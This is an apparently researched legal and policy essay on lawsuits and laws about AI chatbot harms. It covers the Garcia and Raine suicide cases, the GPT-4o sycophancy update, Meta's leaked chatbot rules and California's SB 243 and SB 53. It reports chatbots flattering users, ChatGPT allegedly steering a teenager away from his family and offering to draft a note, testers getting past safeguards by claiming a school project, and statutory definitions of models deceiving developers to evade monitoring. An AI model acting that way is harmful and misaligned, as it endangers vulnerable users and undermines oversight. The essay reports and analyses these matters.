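Goldman argues that a missing age check can't be a defect, because the First Amendment's protection of free speech prevents the government from requiring one. That argument weakened in June 2025, when the Supreme Court upheld a Texas law that requires age checks on pornographic websites.

The failure-to-warn claim depends on who would have read a warning. Under Florida law, a missing warning is not the legal cause of an injury if the person already knew the danger, and the claim also fails if there was a warning but nobody read it. Garcia said she would have acted on a warning. Goldman asks whether she would have seen one, since her son was the one using the app. A warning in the app store might have reached her, but one inside a chat window probably would not have. A 14-year-old who thinks he is in love may also ignore small print saying the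 character isn't real.

### What caused the death

Causation is probably the hardest part of a suicide case to prove. A plaintiff generally has to show that the death would not have happened without the defendant's wrongdoing, and that the connection is close enough for the law to hold the defendant responsible. AEI's *Suicides, Settlements, and Unresolved Chatbot Issues* notes that many factors influence suicides, so courts will have to examine each case separately.

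Sewell's case had unusually strong evidence of causation. His decline followed his use of the app, his journal described his dependence on one character, and he exchanged messages with that character moments before he died. A defendant could have pointed out that Sewell had a diagnosed mood disorder, that his therapist had blamed something else, and that his parents had taken away his phone five days earlier. Teenagers who are already unhappy may also spend more time with chatbots, so the timing of his decline does not prove that the app caused it. The character's last message also did not mention death. To Garcia, "home" plainly meant joining Daenerys by dying, but the company could have said that no one would expect a model to interpret it that way.

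Under Conway's ruling, a product claim must rest on the chatbot's design, but the most persuasive evidence in these cases is usually what the chatbot wrote. Conway connected the two by reasoning that the harmful conversations "were only possible because of the alleged design defects", which was enough for the case to proceed. At trial, Garcia would have needed evidence, perhaps from the company's own tests, that a different design would have produced different conversations.

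Before causation is considered, Florida law requires plaintiffs to show that the defendant owed a duty of care. A defendant ordinarily has no duty to prevent someone else's suicide unless it has taken custody of the person, as a hospital does. Garcia argued that the company's control over the app was similar to custody, but cited no authority for this. Conway did not accept the argument and relied instead on a broader rule that anyone who creates a foreseeable risk must take precautions against it. This rule helps plaintiffs a good deal, because they can use a company's internal warnings to prove that a risk was foreseeable.

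### Section 230

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, passed in 1996, prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of information someone else provided. The law does not protect a company for content it helped create or develop. For chatbot companies, protection therefore depends on whether they helped create the chatbot's reply.

Developers can argue that a chatbot resembles a search engine or a summarising tool because it draws on text that other people wrote, an argument set out in Houston Harbaugh's *Intellectual Property Litigation, Protection, and AI Legal Matters*. They can add that the user shapes the reply by writing the prompt and, on Character.AI, sometimes the character's description. According to Best Law Firms' *AI Companies Face Mounting Claims Over Real-World Harm*, plaintiffs in a case over a shooting at Florida State University counter that ChatGPT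 reasons and communicates directly with users and is not a "passive repository" of other people's information.

The plaintiffs seem to have the better argument when a chatbot is holding an open-ended conversation. A search engine shows a passage from somebody's page, and an injured person can at least look for its author. The model generated the Daenerys character's messages to Sewell, so there was no other author to look for. The developers' case is stronger when a chatbot quotes a web page word for word.

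Courts already disagree about whether Section 230 covers the algorithms that choose posts for users, which is a milder version of this problem. Quinn Emanuel contrasts two rulings. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court let some claims go ahead because TikTok's algorithm had allegedly steered harmful material to a child. In *Patterson v. Meta* (2025), a New York appeals court held that such algorithms were protected, and warned that platforms would otherwise face effectively unlimited liability for what their users post. Both cases involved content that people had made. If a company can lose its protection by recommending someone else's video, it's hard to see how it could keep that protection for text its own model writes.

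Conway never ruled on Section 230. An August 2026 ruling on social media may matter more to chatbot companies. In *People of the State of CA v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (Nguyen, 2026), the federal appeals court for the western states dismissed Meta's attempt to appeal before trial. The reason, quoted in MLex's *Ninth Circuit says Section 230 can't provide Meta, TikTok immunity* (2026), was that Section 230 provides "a defense to liability—not immunity from suit". In federal courts in those states, a company that loses its Section 230 argument early generally has to go through discovery, and perhaps a trial, before it can appeal on that ground. The public may therefore see internal documents even in cases the company eventually wins.

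### Free speech

Character Technologies' main defence was the First Amendment. In its motion, summarised in *Interactive AI Chatbot Liability* (2026), the company compared Garcia's claims to dismissed lawsuits that had blamed music, films, television and video games for suicides. It said that the public has a right to receive a chatbot's speech and that Garcia's lawsuit would restrict it.

Conway agreed that the company could rely on its users' rights. She compared it to a beer seller whom the Supreme Court had allowed to challenge a law on behalf of young men barred from buying beer. But she was "not prepared" to hold, at that stage, that the output was speech. The company had compared its characters to those in video games without explaining why the comparison held. Games are protected because they communicate ideas through plot, dialogue and music. Conway also cited Justice Amy Coney Barrett,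 who had asked in a 2024 case whether a person makes an expressive choice when a platform leaves its decisions to an AI model.

FIRE's *Proposed Amicus Brief in Support of Appeal* (2025) replied that putting words together to convey an intelligible message is the essence of speech, whatever technology does it. Goldman agrees, and thinks the real question is who the speaker is. Garcia had argued that speech requires an intention to express something, but Conway agreed with the defendants that this test applies to conduct, such as burning a flag, and not to words.

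FIRE's argument is persuasive where readers are concerned. A state that banned chatbots from discussing abortion would restrict what people could read, even if no human had composed the answers. But this doesn't mean that a company should escape liability for every injury. AEI, which favours protecting chatbot output, says such protection would likely defeat most injury claims, including negligence, unless the plaintiff could meet the demanding test for incitement to violence. Few chatbot conversations would meet that test, and the Daenerys messages, which appear affectionate and never mention violence, almost certainly would not.

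The two defences also conflict, because a company relying on Section 230 argues that the words came from someone else, while its strongest First Amendment argument is that the words are its own. Goldman suggests that Character Technologies emphasised its users' rights partly to avoid choosing between these positions. In doing so, it gave up some of its best arguments and had to defend a right to receive messages on behalf of users who included a boy it had allegedly harmed.

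### A false statement that fooled nobody

Two days before Conway's ruling, a Georgia state court rejected what was apparently the first defamation suit over a chatbot's output, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Beats Defamation Lawsuit Over ChatGPT Hallucination* (2025). Riehl, a journalist, had asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit involving a gun rights group. ChatGPT wrote that Mark Walters, a radio host associated with the group, was accused of embezzling from it. Riehl knew within 90 minutes that this was false. Walters sued OpenAI.

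He lost on three separate grounds, which Goldman (2025), in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination*, describes.

- **Meaning.** A reasonable reader in Riehl's position would not have taken the output as fact. Riehl had seen ChatGPT invent things before, and OpenAI had warned him repeatedly that it could be wrong.
- **Fault.** Walters had no evidence of what a careful publisher would have done differently. He argued that it was negligent to release a model that OpenAI knew would make false statements. The judge answered that this would make OpenAI liable for every error, however careful it had been. As a public figure, Walters also had to show "actual malice", meaning that OpenAI knew the statement was false or recklessly ignored the risk, and its efforts to reduce errors counted against that.
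- **Damage.** Walters admitted that the statement had done him no harm.

A plaintiff who was fired because an employer believed a false summary could have a stronger case than Walters, with a real loss and a reader who took the claim as fact. That plaintiff would still have to prove fault. The judge in Walters's case assessed fault by comparing OpenAI with industry practice, but Goldman points out that OpenAI is large enough to set that practice, so it may always pass that test.

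The disclaimers worked because Riehl was an experienced user who distrusted the answer. That reasoning doesn't carry over easily to *Garcia*, because Sewell was a child and his mother alleged that he believed the character was real.

### Verdicts and appeals

A social media case is the best guide so far to how a jury might treat these arguments. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent for designing addictive features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*. The jury awarded millions of dollars to one plaintiff, who was a minor when harmed. The companies again raised Section 230 and the First Amendment, but on 9 June the trial judge refused to overturn the verdict or order a new trial, according to Boies Schiller Flexner's *What the Social Media Addiction Cases Foreshadow for AI Tort Litigation*.

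The verdict is encouraging for families suing chatbot companies, because the jury accepted that design choices could injure a particular child. The plaintiff's case rested on negligence, so she did not have to prove that the software was a product. Chatbot plaintiffs may find Section 230 easier to overcome than she did, but the free speech defence harder, because their complaints are more often about what the chatbot said. The law firm Boies Schiller Flexner cautions that the law will stay unsettled until appeals courts rule on these questions.

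A California appeals court refused to revive four school districts' negligence and nuisance claims against Meta, Google, Snapchat and TikTok over children's mental health, according to Law360's *Calif. Panel Won't Reinstate Schools' Social Media Suits*. Institutions that pay for the consequences of an injury may have a weaker claim than the injured person.

Plaintiffs are filing new complaints before the appeals are decided. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that eight state attorneys general and five sets of private plaintiffs filed complaints against OpenAI in one week of October 2026.

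### What legislatures have changed

Since January 2026, California's AB 316 has barred companies that developed, modified or used an AI system from arguing in their defence that the system caused the harm autonomously. They can still dispute causation, argue that the harm was unforeseeable, or blame somebody else. The statute would therefore have changed little in a case like Sewell's, where the dispute is about why a person acted, and it matters more when an AI agent does the damage itself.

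Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced the AI LEAD Act in 2025. The bill would apply product liability law to AI systems and let victims sue developers, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI Chatbot Suits Open New Frontier in Debate Over Online Speech*. Congress could settle whether AI systems are products or services by passing the bill, but it could not remove the First Amendment defence by statute. Plaintiffs would still need to prove that a defect caused their injury.

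The European Union has already decided that software is a product. Its revised Product Liability Directive, which member states must write into national law by 9 December 2026, covers AI systems explicitly and applies to products that come onto the market after that date. An injured person does not have to prove carelessness. The directive also deals with two of the problems in *Garcia*:

- Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and can presume that a product was defective if the company refuses.
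- If technical or scientific complexity makes proof excessively difficult, a court can presume a defect or a causal link once the claimant shows that it is likely. The company can then try to disprove it.

The directive counts medically recognised psychological harm as an injury, which helps plaintiffs in chatbot cases. But under its preamble, information is not a product, so European judges may have to draw the same line between design and content that troubled Conway. They will also have to decide whether the directive's provisions on complexity cover the complexity of a person's reasons for suicide.

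In 2022 the European Commission proposed a companion measure, the AI Liability Directive, which would have helped people who sue for negligence by letting courts presume a link between a company's fault and an AI system's output. The Commission announced in February 2025 that it would withdraw the proposal because it saw no prospect of agreement. Negligence claims in Europe still depend on each country's rules.

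### Strict liability and compulsory insurance

Some scholars want developers to pay for certain harms whether or not they were careless and whether or not a model is a product. Gabriel Weil, a law professor, makes the fullest case in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024). In a negligence case, the plaintiff has to identify a precaution that a reasonable developer would have taken. Weil objects that nobody yet knows how to make an advanced model reliably safe, so a developer could follow every accepted practice and still release something very dangerous. He would treat training and releasing such models as an abnormally dangerous activity, which is how courts classify blasting with explosives. Developers would then have to pay for the damage even if they had been careful, which would give them a reason to look for better precautions or delay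 a release.

Liability works badly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it has. If a release carries a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, the expected harm is $1 billion. But if the developer is worth $50 billion, its expected loss is at most $50 million, one-twentieth of the expected harm. Weil proposes that courts award extra damages in smaller cases where the same conduct might have ended in a catastrophe, and that the law require developers to carry insurance.

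Critics of strict liability object that developers don't receive all the benefits of their models, so if they have to pay for all the harm, they may hold back products that would do more good than damage. The Georgia judge in Walters' case had a similar worry, that liability for every error would make it impossible to run a model like ChatGPT. Insurance is another problem, because insurers set prices using past losses and there are no past AI catastrophes to learn from. They might charge so much, or refuse so often, that they would in effect decide which models the public could use. Weil's supporters think that a project no insurer will cover perhaps should not go ahead, but critics doubt that insurers would know which projects should.

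The case for insurance is easier to make for kinds of harm that have already happened, such as suicides after chatbot conversations. These are far smaller in scale than the disasters Weil has in mind, and insurers now have enough claims to study. Families also need someone who can pay. Character.AI filed for bankruptcy in October 2026, according to CBS News' *Character.ai files for bankruptcy, citing legal and operational woes* (2026). A family that wins a judgment against a bankrupt company may have to share what is left with its other creditors, unless an insurer has to cover the claim.

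## Conversations about suicide reach legislators, 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT. The update led the model to flatter users, endorse their doubts, fuel their anger and urge them to act on impulse. AI researchers call this tendency to please the user sycophancy. About 500 million people used ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. The company changed the model's standing instructions late on 27 April to limit the damage, and began restoring the previous version the next day.

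OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. In one stage of training, the model writes answers, several reward signals score them, and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The April update added a signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. People sometimes prefer answers that agree with them. OpenAI thinks the new signal, combined with other changes that had each looked useful alone, weakened the main signal that had been limiting sycophancy.

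The update did well in OpenAI's automated tests and with the small group of users who tried it. Some expert testers said the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for sycophancy that could have confirmed this, and it launched the update. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users. OpenAI also tested answers to questions about suicide, but its research on emotional reliance was not yet part of the release process. The company later called the launch "the wrong call" and promised that problems with a model's behaviour could block future releases, even when the measurements looked good.

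No law required OpenAI to give this account, and nobody outside the company could check it. The account also exposed OpenAI to legal risk. The company wrote that its staff had been discussing sycophancy in GPT-4o "for a while", which could help a plaintiff show that OpenAI foresaw the danger. Within four months, lawyers for a dead teenager's parents were quoting OpenAI's admission that the model had become too supportive.

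### Adam Raine's conversations

Matthew and Maria Raine sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on 26 August 2025. Their 16-year-old son, Adam, had died by suicide on 11 April, two weeks before the flattering update, which therefore cannot have contributed. The Raines blame features that GPT-4o already had, including its memory of earlier chats, its human-sounding empathy and its habit of validating whatever he wrote. According to their original complaint, they learned of the conversations only by searching his devices after he died.

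Adam began using ChatGPT for homework in September 2024. By late autumn he was telling it about his loneliness, and in December he wrote that the thought of suicide calmed him. ChatGPT replied that many anxious people find comfort in imagining an "escape hatch". From January it answered his questions about methods. It sometimes offered crisis resources but often did not, Fortune (2025) reported, citing the lawsuit.

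Some of the most damaging passages concern Adam's family. ChatGPT told Adam that his brother knew only what Adam let him see, but that ChatGPT had seen everything. When Adam wrote that he wanted to leave a sign of his plans where someone would find it and stop him, ChatGPT urged him not to leave it. Near the end, it told him that he did not owe his parents his survival and offered to help him write them a letter.

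The complaint also alleges that OpenAI's moderation system, which estimates the probability that each message contains material such as self-harm, flagged 377 of Adam's messages. It scored 181 of those above 50% and 23 above 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December to more than 20 a week by April. ChatGPT's memory had recorded that he was 16. Yet according to the complaint, the system never stopped a conversation, and it gave the last photograph he uploaded, which showed his preparations, a self-harm score of 0%.

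These figures come from the family's lawyers. Fewer than half of the flagged messages scored above 50%, so software that assessed each message separately and responded only to high scores would have ignored most of them. But software that tracked the account over time would have easily detected the rise from week to week, and the photograph would have been hard to misread alongside the earlier conversations. The Raines allege that OpenAI could analyse whole conversations and chose not to use that ability to intervene. Discovery could establish whether anyone at the company saw the scores while Adam was alive.

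The complaint also counts 1,275 mentions of suicide by ChatGPT, six times as many as Adam's 213. This is weaker evidence, because a reply that urges someone to call a suicide hotline also mentions suicide.

The parents' *First Amended Complaint* alleges that Altman moved GPT-4o's release forward to 13 May 2024, a day before a Google event, and that OpenAI squeezed months of planned safety testing into a week. It says this rush resulted in conflicting written rules for the model, which was supposed to refuse requests about self-harm and provide crisis resources, but also to assume that users meant well and not ask what they intended.

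### OpenAI's reply and the progress of the case

On the day of the lawsuit, OpenAI acknowledged in a blog post that its safeguards could become less reliable as conversations grew longer. This was significant because Adam had exchanged thousands of messages with ChatGPT.

OpenAI's formal answer, filed on 25 November, was more combative. The company said that ChatGPT had not caused the death and had directed Adam to seek help more than 100 times (Carrier Management, 2025). Adam had told the chatbot that he had shown serious risk factors, including recurring suicidal thoughts, for years before he used it. OpenAI also argued that he had broken its terms of use, which required under-18s to have a parent's permission and barred users from bypassing its safeguards.

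OpenAI and *The Washington Post* counted ChatGPT's warnings to Adam differently. The *Post* analyzed account data from the family's lawyers and found 74 suicide warnings and 243 mentions of hanging by ChatGPT, according to The Free Press Journal's *Here's What A Teen Spoke To ChatGPT Right Before Ending His Own*. The counts may differ because OpenAI included advice to contact trusted people. Under either count, ChatGPT repeatedly told Adam to get help, which supports OpenAI on causation, but it also kept answering him afterwards, which supports the claim that the design was defective.

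In *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025), OpenAI says the parents quoted the chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, so the public could not read them, and said it wanted to limit how much sensitive evidence was made public. By 17 December the family had chosen to keep only part of the transcripts sealed. If the court agrees, the public will be able to judge whether the quotations are fair.

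The case then slowed down. Plaintiffs in seven other lawsuits over ChatGPT asked for a single judge to handle their cases together with the Raines'. OpenAI supported the request, but the Raines objected. On 3 February 2026 Judge Stephen Murphy joined *Raine* with eleven other cases and paused all twelve until they had a judge, according to the Superior Court of California's *Order Re* (2026). The pause stopped new motions over evidence and challenges to the complaints. Coordination avoids contradictory rulings and repeated searches of the same records, but it meant the Raines' case would no longer go ahead of the others.

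In August the new judge, Ethan Schulman, approved four lead lawyers and a six-member steering committee for the plaintiffs, according to MLex's *San Francisco judge approves leadership team for ChatGPT product liability cases* (2026). Microsoft is now also a defendant in the coordinated litigation. Four more people sued in San Francisco on 14 October, and their lawyers expect those cases to join the coordinated litigation, Bernard and Hendrix report. As of early December 2026, there seems to have been no trial and no ruling on whether OpenAI is liable for Adam's death.

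### Meta's rules for chatbots that talk to children

On 14 August 2025, twelve days before the Raines sued, Reuters published parts of an internal Meta document called "GenAI: Content Risk Standards". The document was more than 200 pages long and set out, for staff and contractors, what Meta's chatbots could acceptably say. Under these rules a chatbot could "engage a child in conversations that are romantic or sensual". It could tell a child that their body was attractive, but could not describe a child under 13 as sexually desirable. Meta's legal, public policy and engineering staff and its chief ethicist had approved the document.

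Meta confirmed the document was genuine. It said the passages about children were erroneous and inconsistent with its policies, and that it had removed them after Reuters asked about them.

When the evidence is a saved conversation, like Adam's, a company can say that the model malfunctioned or that the user got around its safeguards. That was harder to say about the leaked document, because people at Meta had written that the output was acceptable and others had approved it. The document did not show how often Meta's chatbots had such conversations with children, or whether any child was hurt. But legislators could object to it without understanding how a model works, and a senator opened an inquiry the day after the leak.

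### Adults posing as teenagers

The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, published a study on 6 August 2025 of how ChatGPT treated young users. Its researchers posed as 13-year-olds and asked about drugs, eating disorders and self-harm. ChatGPT usually warned them, but gave detailed answers once they said the information was for a presentation or school project, according to Fortune (2025). It also wrote suicide notes addressed to parents, siblings and friends.

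Psychiatrist Andrew Clark tested ten chatbots that offered therapy or companionship. He played troubled teenagers who proposed six bad ideas, and recorded whether each chatbot supported them. Nine of the ten supported a depressed girl's wish to stay in her room for a month. Two advocacy groups, ParentsTogether Action and the Heat Initiative, had adults use Character.AI through accounts registered to children.

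| Test, 2025 | Sample | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Center for Countering Digital Hate, ChatGPT | 60 prompts, 1,200 answers | 53% of answers harmful |
| Clark, ten therapy and companion chatbots | 60 answers to harmful proposals | 19 endorsements (32%) |
| ParentsTogether Action and Heat Initiative, Character.AI | 50 hours with 50 characters | 669 harmful interactions |

The rates are not comparable. The 53% comes from repeating the 60 prompts through the interface that software developers use, so it does not measure how ChatGPT treats a 13-year-old's account. Clark's comparison is cleaner because he gave every chatbot the same proposals, but there were only six. The Character.AI figure is a rate over time, about one harmful interaction every four and a half minutes, and a tester looking for such interactions will find them faster than most children would.

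The safeguards failed under fairly mild pressure, such as a claim to be doing a school project, which a real 13-year-old could easily think of. These numbers don't measure how likely a teenager is to get a dangerous answer in ordinary use.

### Letters, orders and a hearing

Officials responded to the Meta document and the deaths together, within a few weeks.

| Date, 2025 | Who acted | What they demanded |
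|---|---|---|
| 15 August | Senator Josh Hawley | Every version of Meta's guidelines, the products they covered and the people responsible for changing them, by 19 September |
| 25 August | 44 attorneys general | That leading AI companies protect children from sexualised and other harmful chats |
| 5 September | Attorneys general of California and Delaware | Information on OpenAI's safety precautions and governance, and fixes where needed |
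| 11 September | FTC | Detailed answers from seven companies about chatbots used as companions |
| 16 September | Senate Judiciary subcommittee | Testimony from parents and experts |
| December | 42 attorneys general | Safeguards against "sycophantic and delusional" outputs, including independent audits |

Of these, the FTC's orders had the clearest legal force. The agency sent them to Alphabet, Character Technologies, Instagram, Meta, OpenAI, Snap and xAI as part of a general study. It asked how the companies made money from users' attention, how they designed and approved characters, how they tested for harm before and after release, and how they enforced their age limits. It also asked what they told parents and what they did with personal information from the chats. The questions cover internal information that a family suing a company can usually get only through discovery. But the answers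 go to the FTC, and the public sees them only if the agency publishes its findings or brings a case.

The attorneys general of California and Delaware supervise the charity that controls OpenAI, so when the company wanted to restructure its business, they could bargain for conditions without proving that ChatGPT had injured anybody. They told OpenAI that the deaths had shaken public confidence in it. In October both let the restructuring go ahead after the company accepted conditions on safety oversight.

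At the Senate hearing, Matthew Raine said that a homework helper had become "a confidant and then a suicide coach" (Fortune, 2025). Megan Garcia, who was still suing Character Technologies, also testified. On 28 October, Hawley and Senator Richard Blumenthal introduced the GUARD Act, which would ban AI companions for minors and require companies to check users' ages.

In the December letter, 42 attorneys general called for independent auditors to look for the problem OpenAI had disclosed in April in its account of a bad update.

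### California's SB 243

California already had a bill, SB 243, which state senator Steve Padilla had introduced in January 2025, three months after Garcia sued and before Adam Raine died. This fits John Kingdon's account of policy windows, in which a crisis does most to change policy when somebody has a proposal ready. Governor Gavin Newsom signed the bill on 13 October, and it took effect on 1 January 2026.

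The law covers "companion chatbots", which it defines as AI systems that give human-like responses, can meet a user's social needs and can sustain a relationship over several conversations. It excludes customer service bots, most video game characters and simple voice assistants. The definition does not depend on how a company markets its product, so a general assistant such as ChatGPT could well fall under it.

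A company that offers a companion chatbot must tell users that it is not human if a reasonable person might be misled. It also needs a published protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing content about suicide or self-harm, which must include referring users who express suicidal thoughts to a crisis service. If the company knows that a user is a minor, it must also:

- tell the user that they are talking to an AI;
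- remind them at least every three hours to take a break and that the chatbot is not human;
- take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from producing sexually explicit images or telling the minor to engage in sexual conduct.

From 1 July 2027, companies must report each year to California's Office of Suicide Prevention, which will publish data from the reports. Each report must state how many crisis referrals the company made in the previous calendar year and describe its protocols for responding to suicidal thoughts, without including personal information.

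Anyone injured by a violation can sue for a court order, legal costs, and either their actual losses or $1,000 per violation, whichever is greater. The minimum matters most to people whose injury is hard to value in money, because a family's losses from a death would normally be far larger. The total minimum depends on how courts count violations. Sending 300 forbidden messages to one user could count as 300 violations, with a minimum of $300,000, or as one failure to maintain a protocol, with a minimum of $1,000.

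SB 243 might have changed little for Adam. ChatGPT was already referring him to crisis services, and the law does not require a company to end a conversation or tell a parent. His family could have argued that a protocol allowing so much discussion of methods did not qualify as one for preventing it. They would still have had to prove that this failure injured him, a problem of causation that also made Garcia's case difficult.

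Lawmakers softened the bill before passing it, removing a requirement for regular third-party audits. On the day he signed it, Newsom vetoed a stricter bill, AB 1064, which would have barred companies from offering companion chatbots to children if the chatbots could foreseeably encourage self-harm or pose certain other dangers. He feared that AB 1064 would amount to banning minors from using chatbots. The law he signed left companion chatbots available to teenagers and relied on warnings, annual reports and private lawsuits.

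### How many users are in distress

On 27 October 2025, two weeks after Newsom signed SB 243, OpenAI estimated in *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* that 0.15% of weekly users have conversations with explicit indicators of potential suicidal planning or intent. ChatGPT then had about 800 million weekly users, so the estimate comes to about 1.2 million people a week. In February 2026, OpenAI put its weekly users above 900 million in *An update on our mental health-related work*. At the same rate, at least 1.35 million people a week would have such conversations.

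The estimate is sensitive to small errors, as OpenAI acknowledged. If its software wrongly flagged one in every thousand users who showed no such signs, that would add about 800,000 people, two-thirds of the estimate. Software that looks for explicit signs will also miss people who only hint at their plans.

Even a perfect count would measure how many users need help, not how many the model harmed. Many people are suicidal before they open ChatGPT. In a US government survey for 2023, about 1.4% of adults said they had made a suicide plan in the past year, so any product with hundreds of millions of users will reach many people in danger. Some of them may be better off after talking to ChatGPT. To estimate harm, researchers would need to know what ChatGPT replied, what happened to the users afterwards, and how similar people fared without it.

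On a set of difficult conversations about suicide and self-harm, OpenAI rated 91% of its newest model's answers as meeting the company's standards, compared with 77% for the previous version. OpenAI chose those conversations because they were hard, so the failure rate in ordinary use is probably lower than 9%. Applying 9% to 1.2 million people would therefore probably overstate the number who get a bad answer each week, at 108,000. A single bad answer in a long conversation may also have a large effect or none.

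SB 243's yearly reports will have the same weakness. A company that gets better at recognising distress will make more referrals, and could look worse than a competitor that misses more cases.

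## States and the European Union write duties to report, 2025 and 2026

Newsom signed SB 53 two weeks before he signed SB 243. SB 53 deals with catastrophic risk, such as a single incident that could kill more than 50 people, while SB 243 deals with individual users in distress. SB 53 was the first state law written specifically for frontier AI, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and Newsom called it a blueprint for other states. New York and Illinois have since passed laws with much of the same wording.

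California's law took effect on 1 January 2026, and the other two take effect a year later. As of early December 2026, California is therefore the only state that requires frontier developers to report critical safety incidents. The European Union has a separate reporting duty, which a single death can trigger.

### What SB 53 requires

*California SB 53* (2025) applies to a company as soon as it starts training a model on which it intends to use more than 10²⁶ computing operations. Fine-tuning and other later training count towards the total. Most of the duties apply only to large frontier developers, defined as those whose revenue, including that of their affiliates, exceeds $500 million.

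A large developer must publish a safety framework and follow it. The framework has to describe, among other things:

- how the company decides that a model's capabilities could pose a catastrophic risk, and what safeguards it then applies;
- how it uses outside parties to assess the risks and the safeguards;
- how it protects unreleased model weights from theft;
- how it identifies and responds to critical safety incidents;
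- how it manages risk from models that it uses internally, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

The law sets no thresholds and prescribes no safeguards, so a company can comply with a weak framework. But breaking a published framework is a violation, whereas the White House commitments of 2023 carried no penalties. The risk of a penalty also gives companies a reason to promise less. A developer may rewrite its framework at any time, as long as it publishes any material change and a justification within 30 days.

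Every frontier developer also has to publish a transparency report when it releases a new or substantially modified model. The report must give the release date, supported languages, types of output, intended uses, restrictions and a way to contact the company. A large developer must also summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results and the role of outside evaluators. A system card that includes all this meets the requirement. Companies can redact trade secrets and anything that would endanger cybersecurity, public safety or national security, but they must keep the full version for five years.

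A developer may use a model internally for months before releasing it, and no transparency report is due in that time. SB 53 partly fills this gap by requiring large developers to send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment they have made of catastrophic risk from internal use. The summaries are confidential and are due every three months, or on another reasonable schedule that the developer chooses.

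The law also bans frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or how they manage that risk. For large developers, the ban also covers statements about whether they are following their frameworks. The law exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances, so an honest but careless mistake can still be a violation.

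### The four kinds of critical safety incident

A frontier developer has to report an event to the state only if it fits one of four descriptions:

1. Someone accesses, alters or takes a frontier model's weights without authorisation, and death or bodily injury results.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. Loss of control of a frontier model causes death or bodily injury.
4. A frontier model uses deceptive techniques against its developer to get around the developer's controls or monitoring, in a way that demonstrates a materially increased catastrophic risk. This does not count if it happens in a test designed to bring out such behaviour.

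The definition of catastrophic risk narrows this list further. The deaths or damage must come from a single incident in which a model gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evades the control of its developer or user, or, without meaningful human oversight, carries out a cyberattack or does something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it. Harm from information that anyone could easily find elsewhere does not count.

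Only the description about deception covers a warning sign before anyone is harmed. If a thief copies a model's weights but nobody has been hurt yet, the developer does not have to tell the state.

Earlier versions of the bill were broader. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025), an analysis written days before the final votes, lists the concessions legislators made to opponents. They limited some categories of incident to those that result in harm, dropped a requirement for independent audits starting in 2030, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million. Anthropic supported the bill, while the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, which represent technology companies, still opposed it.

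The narrowing fits badly with the law's stated purpose. In its findings, the legislature wrote that timely reports would let the government respond when dangerous capabilities emerge, but a state that hears about stolen weights only after someone is injured has lost most of its time to respond. A broader list could overwhelm a small state office with reports of minor failures and cause it to miss the one that mattered. But the legislature could have made the theft of weights reportable in every case and otherwise kept the list narrow, because such thefts are presumably rare and a developer knows what it has lost.

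### Deadlines, readers and penalties

A developer has 15 days from discovering an incident to report it to the Office of Emergency Services. If the incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious physical injury, the developer must tell an appropriate authority, such as the police, within 24 hours.

The reporting form covers the date, the reasons the event qualifies, a short and plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A complete report could be four sentences long. The statute does not require the developer to explain what caused the incident or what it has done to prevent another.

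Few people will read these reports because they are exempt from California's public records law. The Office of Emergency Services or the attorney general may pass them to the legislature, the governor, the federal government or other state agencies, after considering the risks to trade secrets and security. From 1 January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must produce a yearly summary that combines and anonymizes the reports' information. If a summary lists no incidents, readers will not be able to tell whether none happened or nobody reported them.

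Members of the public can also report incidents through the same online portal that developers use, according to Cal OES's *Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (TFAIA)*. Cal OES has to review developers' reports but can choose whether to review the public's.

Only the attorney general can sue over a violation. Large developers face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation, while a smaller frontier developer that hides an incident breaks the law but faces no penalty. For a company with more than $500 million in annual revenue, the maximum penalty for one violation is less than 0.2% of that revenue, so the publicity from a state lawsuit would probably hurt more.

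### New York and Illinois

The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use California's four descriptions almost word for word. They differ from California's law mainly in how fast a developer must report and to whom.

| | California, SB 53 | New York, RAISE Act | Illinois, SB 315 |
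|---|---|---|---|
| Reportable events | Four kinds of critical safety incident | The same four | The same four |
| Deadline | 15 days from discovery | 72 hours from determining, or having facts to reasonably believe, that an incident occurred | 72 hours from having facts to reasonably believe that an incident occurred |
| Imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours | 24 hours | 24 hours |
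| Recipient | Office of Emergency Services | New office in the Department of Financial Services | Emergency management agency and attorney general |
| Maximum penalty, large developers only | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation | $1 million, then $3 million for each later violation |
| Reporting starts | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
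| First yearly summary | 2027 | 2028 | By 1 January 2029 |

When the reporting period starts may matter more than how long it lasts. Suppose a developer has good reason on 1 March to believe that an incident has occurred, but its investigators confirm it only on 20 March. Illinois would require a report by 4 March. New York probably would too, although its law includes two starting points without specifying which one controls. In California, the developer could argue that it discovered the incident on 20 March and had until 4 April. A company operating in all three states will have to meet the earliest deadline, so the 72-hour rule may become the national standard in practice.

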